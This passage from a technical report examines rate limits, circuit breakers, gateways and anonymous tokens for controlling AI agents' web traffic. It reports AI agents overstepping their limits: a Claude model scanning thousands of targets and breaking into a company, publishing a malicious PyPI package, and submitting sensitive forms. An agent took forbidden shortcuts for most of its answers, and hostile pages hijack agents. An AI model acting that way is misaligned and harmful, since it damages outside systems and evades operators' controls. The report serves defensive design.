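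If a throttle had allowed one new target a second and had no limit on its queue, the scan would have taken 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours. With a queue limit of 100, the outcome depends on how fast the model scanned:

| New targets tried per second | Time until the stop | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 second | About 6 |
| 10 | About 12 seconds | About 16 |
| 2 | About 100 seconds | About 105 |
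| 1 or fewer | Never | All 9,000, in 2.5 hours or more |

If the company the model broke into was equally likely to be anywhere in the scan, the chance that it was among the first 16 targets is about 1 in 560.

These figures assume that the working set starts empty, that each address counts as a separate target and that the model can't switch the throttle off. They also assume that the throttle is placed where traffic from the exercise's machines leaves for the internet. The model reached the internet through those machines, so a throttle between the model and the machines would have counted only a few familiar destinations.

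The last row of the table shows the throttle's weakness. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a scan slow enough to pass the throttle could have finished within a single run. A limit of one new target a minute would stretch a scan of 9,000 targets to 150 hours. A cap of, for example, 200 new targets per task would stop even a slow scan. The operator also has to throttle the agents as a group, because 600 agents each contacting one new site a second could reach 9,000 sites in 15 seconds.

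The model started looking elsewhere because it had an impossible task and no way to give it up. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the practice machine was gone. A gateway that refuses new targets could also tell the agent how to end a task it can't finish, giving it less reason to keep searching.

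### Removing internet access altogether

The strictest allowlist permits no outside destinations. In October 2026, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations because of a series of unintended actions on real websites (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form that it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the July incidents and found minimal real-world impact.

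No throttle would have prevented the form submission, because it took only one action on one site. A limit on reach would have helped only if it excluded that site or forbade submitting forms there.

Without the web, evaluators can't observe how a model handles live sites, which change, break and contain things that the designer of a copy wouldn't think to include. Copies also make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt one of the July incidents as a simulation, and two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for the model in the original incident. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. In July it had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

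Cutting access also has to work in practice. The environments in the July incidents were supposed to be offline, but they were online, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

An operator can remove web access from agents that only summarise documents or write code. Other agents, such as those that book appointments, need the web, but the operator can limit them to a short list of sites.

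### Where limits on reach fall short

An allowlist controls only which machines the agent contacts directly. If a permitted machine can reach the internet, it can forward the agent's requests elsewhere, and the gateway records only the request to the permitted machine. The operator therefore has to restrict the permitted machines' outgoing traffic too.

A permitted site can also spread an agent's action to systems the agent never contacts. In another of the July incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A throttle would have counted the upload as one new destination. Many operators would have PyPI on their list of permitted sites, because agents that write code need to download from it. A list that allowed downloads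 but not uploads would have blocked the publication, if the gateway could read the requests and tell the two apart.

Agents have also found ways round restrictions on which sites they may use.

Lists of permitted sites tend to grow. When a task fails because a site is missing, the easiest solution is to add it, and nobody has a similar reason to remove one. If each of 600 agents led to one addition a month, the list would have 7,200 more entries after a year, and every agent could reach all of them. Broad entries make this worse, because a single line that permits everything under a web-hosting company's domain covers all its customers' sites. Operators can slow the growth by deleting entries that no agent has used for a month, or by giving each task its own list, since an agent that renews library books, for example, needs only one site.

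Research tasks are the hardest to fit into a list. When a user asks for a cheaper flat, the useful sites are often ones that neither the user nor the operator could have named beforehand. A throttle handles these tasks better. If the agent opens 40 new sites at once, the first 5 load immediately and the last loads after 35 seconds, which is tolerable for a task that would take a person an afternoon. But if the agent opens 150 search results at once, 145 of them go into the queue, and the throttle stops the agent as it would a worm. The operator could raise the queue limit to 200 for research agents, but a scan of 2 targets a second could then run for over three minutes before the throttle stopped it. Alternatively, the operator could have the agent's software open the results in smaller batches.

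## Circuit breakers in the browser

A browser carries out an agent's actions, so it has better information about them than a gateway, which has to infer them from requests. It can also hold an action before anything leaves the user's machine. Browsers have long limited how many connections they open to one server, and some newer ones restrict which sites an agent may use. No browser maker seems to have documented a breaker that counts an agent's actions on a site and stops them once they pass a limit. Such a breaker would be fairly simple to build and would catch a single agent stuck in a loop. It might never trip for 600 agents running in separate browsers, because each browser would count only its own agent's actions.

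### What a browser can record

A website receives a request, a network address and whatever the sender's software reveals about itself. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that a site usually can't tell whether its response appears on one person's screen or goes to a program that stores and indexes it.

The browser can record whether a person or an agent started an action. A person's click arrives from the operating system as a mouse event, while an agent sends a command, either from within the browser or through its remote-control interface. The browser also records which tab and page caused each request. If an agent's click loads a page with 60 images, the browser can count one action where the site receives 61 requests.

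If the agent is part of the browser, the browser can also link each action to the user's instruction and list every site involved in the task. The browser handles form data before encryption and responses after decryption, so it can detect that an agent is submitting the same form for the sixth time and getting the same error.

Some agents control the whole desktop and move the mouse through the operating system, so their clicks look like a person's to the browser. An agent that can run scripts may not need a browser.

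### A breaker that pauses the task and asks

A browser breaker could work as follows, with thresholds chosen only for illustration:

1. **Label.** When the agent requests an action, the browser records the time, task, site and type of action. Loading a page is one type, and submitting a form is another.
2. **Count.** The browser counts the agent's page loads on each site over the last minute and its submissions over the last ten minutes. The counts cover all tabs and tasks, so the agent can't get a new allowance by opening another tab.
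3. **Trip.** If the next action would be the 31st page load or the sixth submission, the browser holds it before sending anything.
4. **Pause.** The browser refuses all further agent actions on that site and freezes the tabs the agent opened there, because a page's own scripts can keep sending requests. The user can still visit the site by hand.
5. **Ask.** The browser shows the user the site, the count and the latest result, for example that the assistant has submitted the booking form five times and received an error each time. The user can end the task, allow a few more actions or take over.
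6. **Resume.** If the user allows more, the browser passes one action and checks the result. If the same error comes back, it pauses again. If the user doesn't answer, the task stays paused.

An agent that submits a booking form with a badly formatted date every five seconds overnight would send 5,760 forms in eight hours. The breaker would hold the sixth submission, 25 seconds after the first, and the user would find one question in the morning. The limits could also vary with the task, as in the quotas Shapira and colleagues proposed.

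Users can answer some of these questions better than others. A resident who needs one booking can easily tell that five are too many, but has no way of knowing whether the town's server can cope with another 30 page loads, and will probably allow them.

### Chromium's throttle for failing servers

The closest thing to this breaker in a real browser is a throttle that Chromium's developers added in 2011 for requests to failing servers. Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome and most agent browsers. The developers were worried about browser extensions that contact a server regularly and retry immediately when it fails. With enough users, such an extension can keep an overloaded server from recovering.

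The throttle counted 500, 503 and 509 errors, which suggest an overloaded server. It ignored the first two errors from an address. After the third, the browser refused new requests to that address for up to 0.7 seconds, and each further error made the wait 1.4 times longer, to a maximum of 15 minutes. The browser shortened each wait by a random amount of up to 40% so that browsers wouldn't all retry at once. A program that retried every second would have got fewer than 30 requests through in the first hour, compared with 3,600 without the throttle.

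This is a circuit breaker with a growing waiting time. It also exempted requests that seemed to come from a person's click, so browsers have long made the distinction between people and programs that an agent breaker needs.

Chromium first applied the throttle to all web traffic and later narrowed it to requests from extensions, probably because it interfered with ordinary web pages. When developers deliberately made their own servers fail to test how a page handled errors, the browser blocked their requests. A page could also stay broken for a while after its server had recovered. Extensions were the original concern, so the narrower rule kept most of the benefit.

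Browsers also cap the number of connections to one host, usually at six under HTTP/1.1. The cap limits how many requests run at once, so it barely slows requests to a site that answers quickly. Under HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, one connection can carry a hundred or more requests at once. An agent that needs several seconds to choose each click will rarely reach either limit.

### Controls on agents in Chrome and Atlas

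In December 2025, Google described its security design for agents in Chrome. For each task, the browser keeps one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. Before a site is added to either set, a separate check decides whether it is relevant to the user's task. A second AI model compares a description of each planned action with the user's goal and can block the action. Neither the check nor the model receives the content of web pages, so a hostile page can't use its content to cause a site to be added or an action to be approved.

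Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps, including signing in with a saved password, making a purchase, sending a message and opening sensitive sites such as banks. The user can stop the agent or take over at any time.

OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a similar mix of limits. Its agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. On sensitive sites such as banks, it paused unless the user was watching. Users could also run the agent logged out, which kept it away from their accounts.

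These controls mostly limit reach. They would help if someone posted a comment on a travel article instructing every agent that summarises it to load the town's booking page, since that page is irrelevant to the summary. They would do little to limit 600 agents whose users all asked for an appointment, because the site is relevant to each task. A confirmation requirement makes the agent wait for the user before the final booking, but the agent can still reload the list of free slots a thousand times without confirmation.

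Limits on reach matter in a browser because an agent there often has access to everything the user is logged in to. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security company Trail of Bits tested several agent browsers and found that weak isolation brought back kinds of attack that browser makers had spent decades learning to prevent. A hostile page could make an agent fetch private data from another site and pass it on. The browser's same-origin policy stops ordinary web pages from doing this by keeping a script on one site from reading another site's data, but an agent that can read both sites can carry data between them.

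Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to agents. The browser would list every site whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent could send requests to any site. If it has one site, the agent could contact only that site. If it has two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. An agent that had read the travel article could not open the booking page, and an agent comparing prices could not open a second shop's page after reading the first. The rule would not limit how often an agent contacts a single site.

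Trail of Bits also found that many agent browsers were weeks or months behind on security updates. An attacker who takes over the browser itself could switch off any breaker inside it.

### Budgets that the model can't exceed

A browser breaker has to work even when the model ignores it. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) reports measurements from an agent that came second in a contest that required agents to find information on live websites using each site's own menus and forms. The agent's model only proposes actions, and a separate program, the executor, carries out or rejects each one.

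An early version let the model open any web address directly. Han audited a run of 70 tasks and found 692 such calls. The agent had queried a site's data service directly in 18 tasks and visited search engines in 21, and 58% of its correct answers came from these forbidden shortcuts. Han then limited the executor to a fixed list of actions that no longer included opening an address, running a script or sending a web request. In a later run of 24 tasks, the agent reached every final page through the site's own interface and never used a search engine.

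The executor also limits each task to 80 steps, 30 minutes, 2 page reloads and 15 uses of the back button. If the model requests a third reload, the executor blocks it and returns the reason.

In ten tasks the agent kept repeating actions that had no effect, so Han had added notes saying that nothing on the page had changed. The model mentioned the notes in its reasoning but kept repeating the actions. It still solved none of the ten tasks and used the same 400 steps in total.

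Two automatic stops caused false trips. One ended a task after six steps without a change on the page. Han removed it because it ended a task that would have succeeded and rescued none. The other ended a task after ten scrolls in a row and cut off an agent reading a long table, so Han added the condition that the page had also stopped changing. Detecting changes was difficult too, because the first version missed changes inside embedded frames and reported successful clicks as failures. A browser breaker that compares results could make the same mistake.

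The samples are small and all come from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Han built the limits to follow the contest's rules and finish tasks, not to protect websites, so the results show that an executor can keep an agent within a budget but not whether websites benefit.

| Control | Limits rate? | Limits reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium's throttle | Yes, after server errors | No |
| Connection cap | Only simultaneous requests | No |
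| Chrome's sets of sites | No | Yes |
| Confirmations in Chrome | Only for sensitive steps | Partly |
| Restrictions in Atlas | Only by pausing on sensitive sites | Yes |
| Trail of Bits' proposed rule | No | Yes |
| Han's closed action set | No | Yes |
| Han's budgets | Total per task, not per period | No |

### Six hundred browsers

Each browser counts only its own traffic. When 600 residents' agents overload the appointment site with 20 requests a second, each browser records only two page loads a minute, far below the threshold of 30. Han's budgets wouldn't prevent the overload either. If each of the 600 agents used its 80 steps over 30 minutes, with one request per step, the site would get about 27 requests a second.

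The browser's maker could add up all its users' counts, but it would then hold a record of where their agents go. It would also be running something closer to a gateway.

Chromium's old throttle offers a partial solution, because it reacted to the site's errors instead of the browser's own count. Six hundred browsers that receive errors can all slow down without sharing information. Suppose the overloaded site answers the requests it can't serve with a 503, and each agent that gets one waits two minutes before trying again. The load settles at about 9 requests a second instead of 20, and the site serves 5 of those 9 and refuses the rest. Chromium's own settings would have been too weak for this, since a first wait of 0.7 seconds makes no difference to an agent that returns every 30 seconds. The approach also requires the site to keep sending errors when it is already overloaded.

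Two recent proposals would help browsers or sites act before that point. In one, the site publishes its limits, and in the other, each browser carries an anonymous allowance.

### Limits that a site publishes

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, which a site places at a standard address. It follows the model of robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to avoid.

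A rule in the file allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on specified parts of the page. It can also limit the action's rate, cap simultaneous actions, restrict the hours when the action is permitted or require a person to confirm it. One example allows an agent to click a "Post" button ten times an hour. The file can also contain plain-language guidelines and point agents to a programming interface, which usually takes fewer requests than clicking through pages.

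The software that drives the browser checks the rules before it carries out a click, so a forbidden click never reaches the page. Marro and colleagues wrote a library that reads the rules file and a tool that helps site owners create one. They don't report a trial on live websites.

With the file, the browser breaker would use a threshold from the site instead of a guessed one. But the rate limit in the example gives only a number and a period, so it is unclear whether all agents share it. If each browser counts separately, total traffic can still grow with the number of agents, as it can under any per-agent limit, and the town would have to tighten the limit as more agents came. The town could also use the permitted hours to keep agents away for the first ten minutes after nine o'clock, which would protect the server but disadvantage residents who rely on an assistant.

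The file needs no accounts or tokens, so it reveals little about users, though a browser that fetches it may reveal that its user has an agent. Sites could also use the file to forbid agents altogether, which would make the web less open. Some people use agents as accessibility tools, and Marro and colleagues say that today's blanket blocking harms these tools. They also warn that a malicious site could hide instructions to the agent in the guidelines, so agents must treat the file as untrusted.

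**Compliance is voluntary.** Major search engines obey robots.txt, but companies that scrape the web for data often ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect large agent products to cooperate because sites would block them less often, and hope that sites can then concentrate on blocking agents that don't. But anyone can build a version of Chromium without the check, and such browsers would be hard to identify, since one that ignores the file but sends only two requests a minute looks much like one that obeys it.

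### Anonymous allowances

The other proposal lets the site enforce the limit without learning who its visitors are. To limit each visitor, a site has to recognise them when they return, normally through an account, a stable address or, for agents, a signed identity. According to Cloudflare, access to the web can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but no widely used system provides all three.

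Privacy Pass, a cryptographic system, solves part of this problem. It gives a browser a batch of tokens after a check, such as a solved puzzle, and the browser later redeems them on other sites. Nobody can link a redeemed token to the person who received it. However, a site can't cancel tokens already issued if their holder misbehaves. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) adds that one-time tokens can't limit a particular client, because nothing links the client's repeated requests for more tokens.

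Anonymous credit tokens replace the batch with a single credential with a hidden balance. According to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, only one request can use the credential at a time, so an agent couldn't spend the same balance through twenty tabs at once. The slides also report that Cloudflare and Google were exploring these tokens to rate-limit AI agents.

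Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, would build a system for the whole web from these parts. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, published a description of the design. On the appointment site it might work like this:

1. A resident has a newspaper subscription. The newspaper acts as an Anchor, a party that vouches for people it has a relationship with, and gives the resident's browser an Endorsement.
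2. The browser trades the Endorsement for a Credential from the site's Moderator, the party that manages its rate limits. This is usually the site itself. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one. It can refuse an Endorsement that someone has already used, so a visitor can't keep trading in the same one for new Credentials.
3. The Credential starts with a balance of, for example, 20. With each request, the browser proves that the balance is high enough, and the Moderator raises or lowers it without learning the amount. To cut a visitor off, the Moderator doesn't return the updated Credential.

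The limit works only if Endorsements are hard to collect. An operator that wanted its 600 agents to pass as 600 residents would need 600 subscriptions or something equally scarce. PACT therefore makes it hard for one sender to pose as many senders, which neither a browser breaker nor a published limit can do.

The design doesn't cap the total number of requests from 600 real residents. With 20 page loads each, their agents could still send 12,000 requests at nine o'clock. The design does seem to let the town require more units per page at busy times. At five units a page, the same balances would allow 2,400 page loads, which the site could serve in eight minutes.

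One way for an agent to take part is to carry its user's Credential. The site then can't tell from the Credential whether the agent or the user sent a request. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) acknowledges that the user bears the consequences of the agent's behaviour. An agent stuck in a loop could use up the balance, and the site would then refuse the user too. If several sites share a Moderator, the user could lose access to all of them. Users therefore have their own reason to want a breaker in the browser, since it would stop the loop before the balance ran out.

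Alternatively, an operator can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents. It could then issue as many Endorsements as it liked, and the site's main defence would be to stop trusting that Anchor. Because Anchors are hidden, the site would have to give these agents the same starting balance as everyone else. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest a separate pool of Anchors for agents. This would let the site give agents a different balance, but the site would then know that the visitor is an agent.

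### Objections and present state

PACT's privacy depends on how many Anchors a Moderator trusts. Schlesinger and colleagues note that if a Moderator trusts only one, nothing about where an Endorsement came from is hidden. Cloudflare adds that sites can still link visits through network addresses, cookies or timing, despite the tokens.

Critics worry more about who would be excluded. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) argues that PACT would break legitimate traffic that has no one to vouch for it, including web archives, security research, feed readers, unusual browsers and users of the anonymity network Tor. It also predicts that people will collect tokens in bulk to sell. Sites might then demand hardware attestation, a proof from the device's maker about which software it runs. Google abandoned a similar proposal in 2023, and Mozilla opposes attestation because it would let a few companies decide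 which devices and browsers may use the web. Cloudflare concedes that once visitors can prove something about themselves, sites could start requiring that proof.

In Mozilla's design, each site can choose its Moderator, and each Moderator can choose its Anchors. A visitor without a suitable Endorsement could still earn a Credential by older methods, such as solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. But Mozilla reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. An uncooperative agent can therefore use this route to collect new balances if a site keeps it open, but closing it shuts out the people the critics describe.

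None of this is in use yet. Participants at a May 2026 workshop agreed that AI agents in browsers count as user agents, the same category as browsers themselves (Schlesinger, 2026). Cloudflare announced PACT in June with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. The architecture draft followed on 6 July, submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. It is an individual submission, so it has no official standing. PACT was still not live at the end of July (Manic, 2026). The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the design, but the list isn't part of a working group, which is what normally turns a draft into a standard.

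## Circuit breakers in gateways

A gateway that carries the traffic of six hundred browsers can detect that together they are overloading the appointment site, which no browser can detect from its own count of two page loads a minute. Companies already use gateways that limit what agents do, but most of these count by agent or by tool, and they refuse only what exceeds a limit instead of stopping the whole stream. An operator could build a circuit breaker from the parts of these gateways, as long as all the operator's gateways share one count.

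### One tool call through an operator-side gateway

Suppose a resident asks an assistant to cancel Tuesday's appointment, and the agent calls the cancellation tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a gateway for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. If the operator of the 600 agents used the same design and added a count for the target, the call would go through six steps:

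1. **Identify.** The gateway checks a short-lived credential that only this agent has, and a token for the resident. It exchanges them for a narrower token that names both, so the agent can't do anything the resident isn't allowed to do. The call also carries an identifier for the task.
2. **Check the policy.** A separate program, the policy engine, receives the agent, the resident, the tool and the arguments. The arguments matter because cancelling one appointment and cancelling all of them may use the same tool. In the Kubernetes version, an agent may change how many copies of a service are running but may not set the number to zero.
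3. **Update the counts.** The gateway adds the call to the totals for the agent, the operator and the appointment site.
4. **Decide.** It allows the call, holds it for a person's approval, or refuses it because a total is too high or a breaker is open.
5. **Forward.** The call goes to a tool server, which holds the password for the town's site. The agent never has the password, so it can't go round the gateway.
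6. **Log.** The gateway records the call, the decision and the task identifier.

The original design limits calls per agent, tool and session. The closest it comes to counting by target is a limit on the number of changes to any one object, and those objects are all in the operator's own system.

If a call needs approval, the gateway shows a person the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. The approval applies only to that call and expires. The operator can block all of an agent's calls at step 1 by revoking its identity, though the program may keep running. The design has not been tested, and the paper gives no figures for delay or for attacks stopped.

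The order of steps 2 and 3 affects who runs out of allowance. The AgentCore gateway from Amazon Web Services (AWS) counts each call before checking the policy. *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* warns that a forbidden call still counts towards the limit, so an agent that keeps making forbidden calls can exhaust an allowance it shares with others. Checking the policy first avoids this. The gateway should then count refusals separately, because a sudden rise in them is a strong sign that hostile content has hijacked an agent.

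Step 1 also determines whose total a call counts toward. If an agent passes on its user's token, AgentCore counts the agent's calls as the user's. If the agent logs in as itself, all its users share one allowance.

### Which gateways count by target

Agent Router, called Envoy AI Gateway until September 2026, is an open-source gateway that grew out of requirements Bloomberg engineers drew up in 2024. Bloomberg uses it in production, according to SecurityBrief. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent Router* explains that the gateway authenticates the agent, chooses a destination, applies the rules, and then translates the request into the format the destination expects. The gateway can cap the amount of text sent to and from AI models for each team, application, or model. The post also notes that one task may need a few requests and another two hundred, which makes it hard to choose a single limit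 per agent.

Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* describes tool-call permission rules that can depend on the tool, the caller and the arguments. The gateway applies the first rule that matches. It gets its rate limiting and circuit breaking from Envoy, the general-purpose proxy it runs on. Envoy's "circuit breakers" cap simultaneous connections and requests to a service, so they have no waiting time or trial requests.

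Other gateways limit calls to individual tools. Tyk counts calls separately for each agent's key and each tool, so one agent can't use up another's allowance, but 600 agents have 600 allowances for the same tool. An example in agentgateway's *Rate limiting for MCP* allows 3 calls a minute to expensive tools and 10 to each of the others. According to the same page, connecting to a tool server, listing its tools and calling one takes three to five web requests. A limit of 5 requests a second may therefore allow only one new session a second.

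AgentCore comes closest to what the appointment site needs. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, an operator can set limits by caller, target or tool. In an AWS example, a target named "Booking" gets 100 requests a second, and every other target gets its own limit of 10. The operator could limit the appointment site to 4 requests a second across all 600 agents, and could also add a limit per user, because a request must pass every limit that applies to it.

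However, a target in AgentCore is a service that the operator has registered. If the agents open the town's booking page with a general web-browsing tool, the gateway counts all calls to that tool together, whichever site they go to. To count calls to each site separately, the operator would have to group them by the web address in their arguments. Agentgateway can compute its grouping key from the content of a request, so this looks possible there, but its documentation gives no example.

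These are all rate limits, which would only slow a harmful stream of requests. To turn AgentCore's limit into a breaker, the operator could run a monitoring program that sets the limit to zero when it detects a burst. After a wait, the program could allow 1 request a second as a trial. The main weakness is the delay, since a limit of zero can take up to 30 seconds to take effect, according to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*. At 20 requests a second, up to 600 more would pass before then, or 120 if the limit of 4 a second was already in place.

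### Ten gateways that each count two requests a second

A large operator runs several copies of its gateway so that no single machine has to handle all the traffic. If a site can serve 5 requests a second but is sent 20, spread evenly over ten gateways, each gateway receives only 2 a second. A detector on each gateway that raises the alarm when traffic stays above 5 a second will therefore miss the overload.

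Rate limits have the same problem. Envoy Gateway's *Rate Limiting* gives an example in which a limit of 50 requests a minute becomes 100 with two copies of the gateway. With ten copies, a limit of 4 a second becomes 40. The operator could divide the limit by ten, but this works only if traffic is spread evenly. If one copy receives all of a harmless flow of 3 requests a second, it allows 0.4 a second and refuses the rest.

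The gateways therefore need to combine their counts. There are three basic ways to do it, all older than AI agents.

With a **central counter**, every gateway checks one shared database before it passes a request. The count is exact, so the breaker trips at the same moment it would with a single gateway. But each request must wait for this check, which takes about a millisecond within a data centre and can take more than a hundred between continents. All requests to a popular target also update the same number, so the database can become a bottleneck during a burst.

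With **periodic merging**, each gateway keeps its own count and exchanges totals with the others every few seconds. Requests don't have to wait, but the combined total is always slightly out of date. Suppose the breaker should trip at 50 requests in ten seconds, and the gateways merge counts every five seconds. At 20 requests a second, the total reaches 50 after 2.5 seconds, but the breaker doesn't trip until the merge at 5 seconds, when 100 requests have passed. If all 600 agents send a request at the same instant, all 600 get through.

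Gateways can merge their request counts by adding them, but adding their counts of distinct agents would count an agent twice if it used two gateways. HyperLogLog avoids this by having the gateways keep the largest of their stored values for each of its groups. The result is exactly what one gateway would have stored if it had received all the traffic.

With **pre-allocated shares**, a coordinator gives each gateway part of the allowance in advance, for example 5 of the 50 requests. The gateways can't exceed the total, and a request has to wait only when its gateway runs out and asks for more. But requests can fail at one gateway while others still have unused shares. Handing out smaller shares more often reduces this problem but takes more messages.

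| Method | Delay per request | Accuracy | If the network splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | One trip to the database | Exact | Gateways that can't reach it have no count |
| Periodic merging | None | Behind by up to one interval | Each part counts only its own traffic |
| Pre-allocated shares | None until a share runs out | Never too many, sometimes too few | Each gateway uses up its share, then refuses |

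Network splits affect periodic merging the most. If a split divides the ten gateways into two groups of five, each group counts 10 requests a second, and its breaker trips later than it should. A gateway cut off on its own counts 20 requests in ten seconds, and its breaker never trips.

A combination of local and central counting would suit a breaker well. If ten gateways together pass more than 50 requests in ten seconds, at least one of them must have passed more than 5. Each gateway can therefore count locally and request the others' totals only when its own count exceeds 5. This detects every burst over the limit while the gateways are in contact, and ordinary traffic to quiet sites causes no messages between them. Another option is to send all requests for the same target through the same gateway, which makes a local count sufficient, but the count is lost if that gateway fails.

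Agentgateway's *Rate limiting* describes local counters and a central one. The local counters disappear when a gateway restarts, so a gateway that crashes during a burst comes back with a full allowance.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a gateway can't reach the central counter, it has to either let requests through uncounted (fail open) or refuse them all (fail closed). By default, agentgateway fails closed and returns an error, though one of its sample configurations fails open. AgentCore fails open, and AWS tells customers not to rely on its rate limits alone for security.

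The argument for failing open is that the agents are usually working properly. Suppose the counter breaks down for an hour on the last day to apply for benefits, when there is no burst. A gateway that fails closed would stop every agent at every site, causing a larger failure than most bursts would, and some residents would miss the deadline.

The case for failing closed is strongest for actions that an operator can't undo. If the counter fails while a faulty agent is cancelling appointments, failing open removes the only thing that would have stopped the agent. The agent may even have caused the failure by overloading the counter with a burst of requests. An attacker who knows that the gateway fails open also has a reason to attack the counter first.

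The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *L* be the value of the work lost if the gateway closes, *H* the harm an uncontrolled burst would do, and *p* the chance that one happens while the counter is down. Failing closed is better if

*pH* > *L*

Let *p* be the chance of a burst of agent actions during an hour when the gateway's counter is down. If blocking actions for that hour costs $1,000 in lost work and a run of cancellations would do $50,000 of harm, failing closed is better when *p* is above 2%. If the worst outcome is a slow website and $2,000 of harm, failing closed is better only when *p* is above 50%. Because bursts can bring down counters, *p* is higher than the share of ordinary hours with a burst.

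An operator can make this choice separately for each action. The gateway could block cancellations and payments while the counter is down, but let agents read pages under a local limit. Envoy Gateway supports running local and central limits together. If each of the ten gateways also had a local limit of 1 request a second, the site would receive at most about 10 requests a second after the central limit failed open. That is still twice the site's capacity, but its queue would grow by 5 requests a second instead of 15.

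How long a gateway waits for the counter also matters. Agentgateway waits 10 seconds by default, so at 20 requests a second, about 200 requests would be waiting before the first one failed or went through.

### What a site's gateway adds

Suppose the 600 agents belong to five operators with 120 agents each. Each operator's gateway counts 4 requests a second to the appointment site and correctly lets them pass, because the site could serve that many. Only the town's own gateway counts the combined 20 requests a second.

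The town's gateway doesn't receive the agents' instructions, though, so a cancellation that a resident asked for looks the same as one that a hostile web page caused. The gateway often can't group related requests either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommends that sites slow down the specific bots that cause trouble, but adds that this is difficult when bots use misleading names or spread their requests over many network addresses.

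Web Bot Auth addresses the misleading names by having operators sign their agents' requests:

1. The operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its website.
2. For each request, the operator's software uses the private key to sign the name of the target site, the current time and an expiry time. It sends the signature in the request's headers.
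3. The site's gateway looks up the public key and checks the signature.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. A person who copies a signed request can't use the signature at another site or after it expires. By contrast, any program can claim to be Chrome in the User-Agent header.

*AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard were already signing agent traffic in this way by January 2026. These are large companies, and signing is voluntary. An agent that works in its user's own browser can send unsigned requests, and the site will probably treat it as a person.

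**A signature identifies a key, and one operator can hold many keys.** If the town allows each signed identity 1 request a second, an operator with 20 domain names and 20 keys gets 20 a second. Domain names are cheap, so they are a much weaker obstacle than the newspaper subscriptions in the PACT example. The town could make all unfamiliar identities share one allowance, so that extra keys would not raise the total. But honest newcomers would share it too, and someone with enough fake identities could crowd them out.

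Shared keys cause the opposite problem. If a large provider signs for all its customers with one key, 600 residents' assistants appear as a single visitor sending 20 requests a second. When one of them misbehaves, the town can only slow or block all 600. The signature also doesn't show what the agent is trying to do or whether its user knows.

### The dispute over identification

Srinivasan, a lawyer, argues that nobody can enforce rules against parties they can't identify, and that sites without reliable identification will put their content behind paywalls and logins. Her legal argument rests on a 2021 decision in which the US Supreme Court made liability for computer fraud depend on whether someone got past a technical barrier rather than whether they broke a written policy. A page that requires a valid signature would plausibly count as such a barrier. In a lawsuit against the AI company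 Perplexity, Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet browser identified itself as ordinary Chrome.

EFF also wants bots that collect data from websites to identify their operator, purpose and contact details, and wants operators to accept requests to slow down. But it warns that CAPTCHAs and browser fingerprinting, which sites use on visitors who don't identify themselves, reduce privacy and make sites harder to use.

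The main objection is that identification gives power to whoever decides which identities are accepted. Srinivasan herself warns that a cartel could form if only agents approved by a few identity providers can use the web, and suggests simpler registration and exemptions for hobbyists and open-source developers. It is also unclear why a person's assistant should have to identify itself on a page anyone can read anonymously.

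*Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes a compromise in which an agent has the same rights as the person it represents. If people can read a page without logging in, so can their agents, and a paying subscriber's agent gets what the subscriber gets. The agent would use signed headers to state which system it is, what kind of user it represents (anonymous, logged in or subscribed) and its purpose, such as personal use or collecting training data, but it wouldn't have to name the user.

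Sites would then set graduated limits for agents and block only those that behave maliciously. Anonymous personal agents would get a modest free allowance, subscribers' agents would get a larger one, and companies collecting training data would negotiate a licence.

The proposal responds to a change in how websites treat crawlers. By January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search engines' crawlers. Publishers had good reason to do this, since in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched about 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with about 14 for Google's. But a general block also keeps out an assistant that checks a single page for a resident.

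Graduated limits are vulnerable to false declarations of purpose, even when the declarations are signed. A signature shows who made the declaration, but not whether it is true, so a company collecting training data could claim personal use. The free allowance would still limit how much it could take. The town would also need a limit on total traffic, because 600 honest assistants could overload the site while staying within their allowances.

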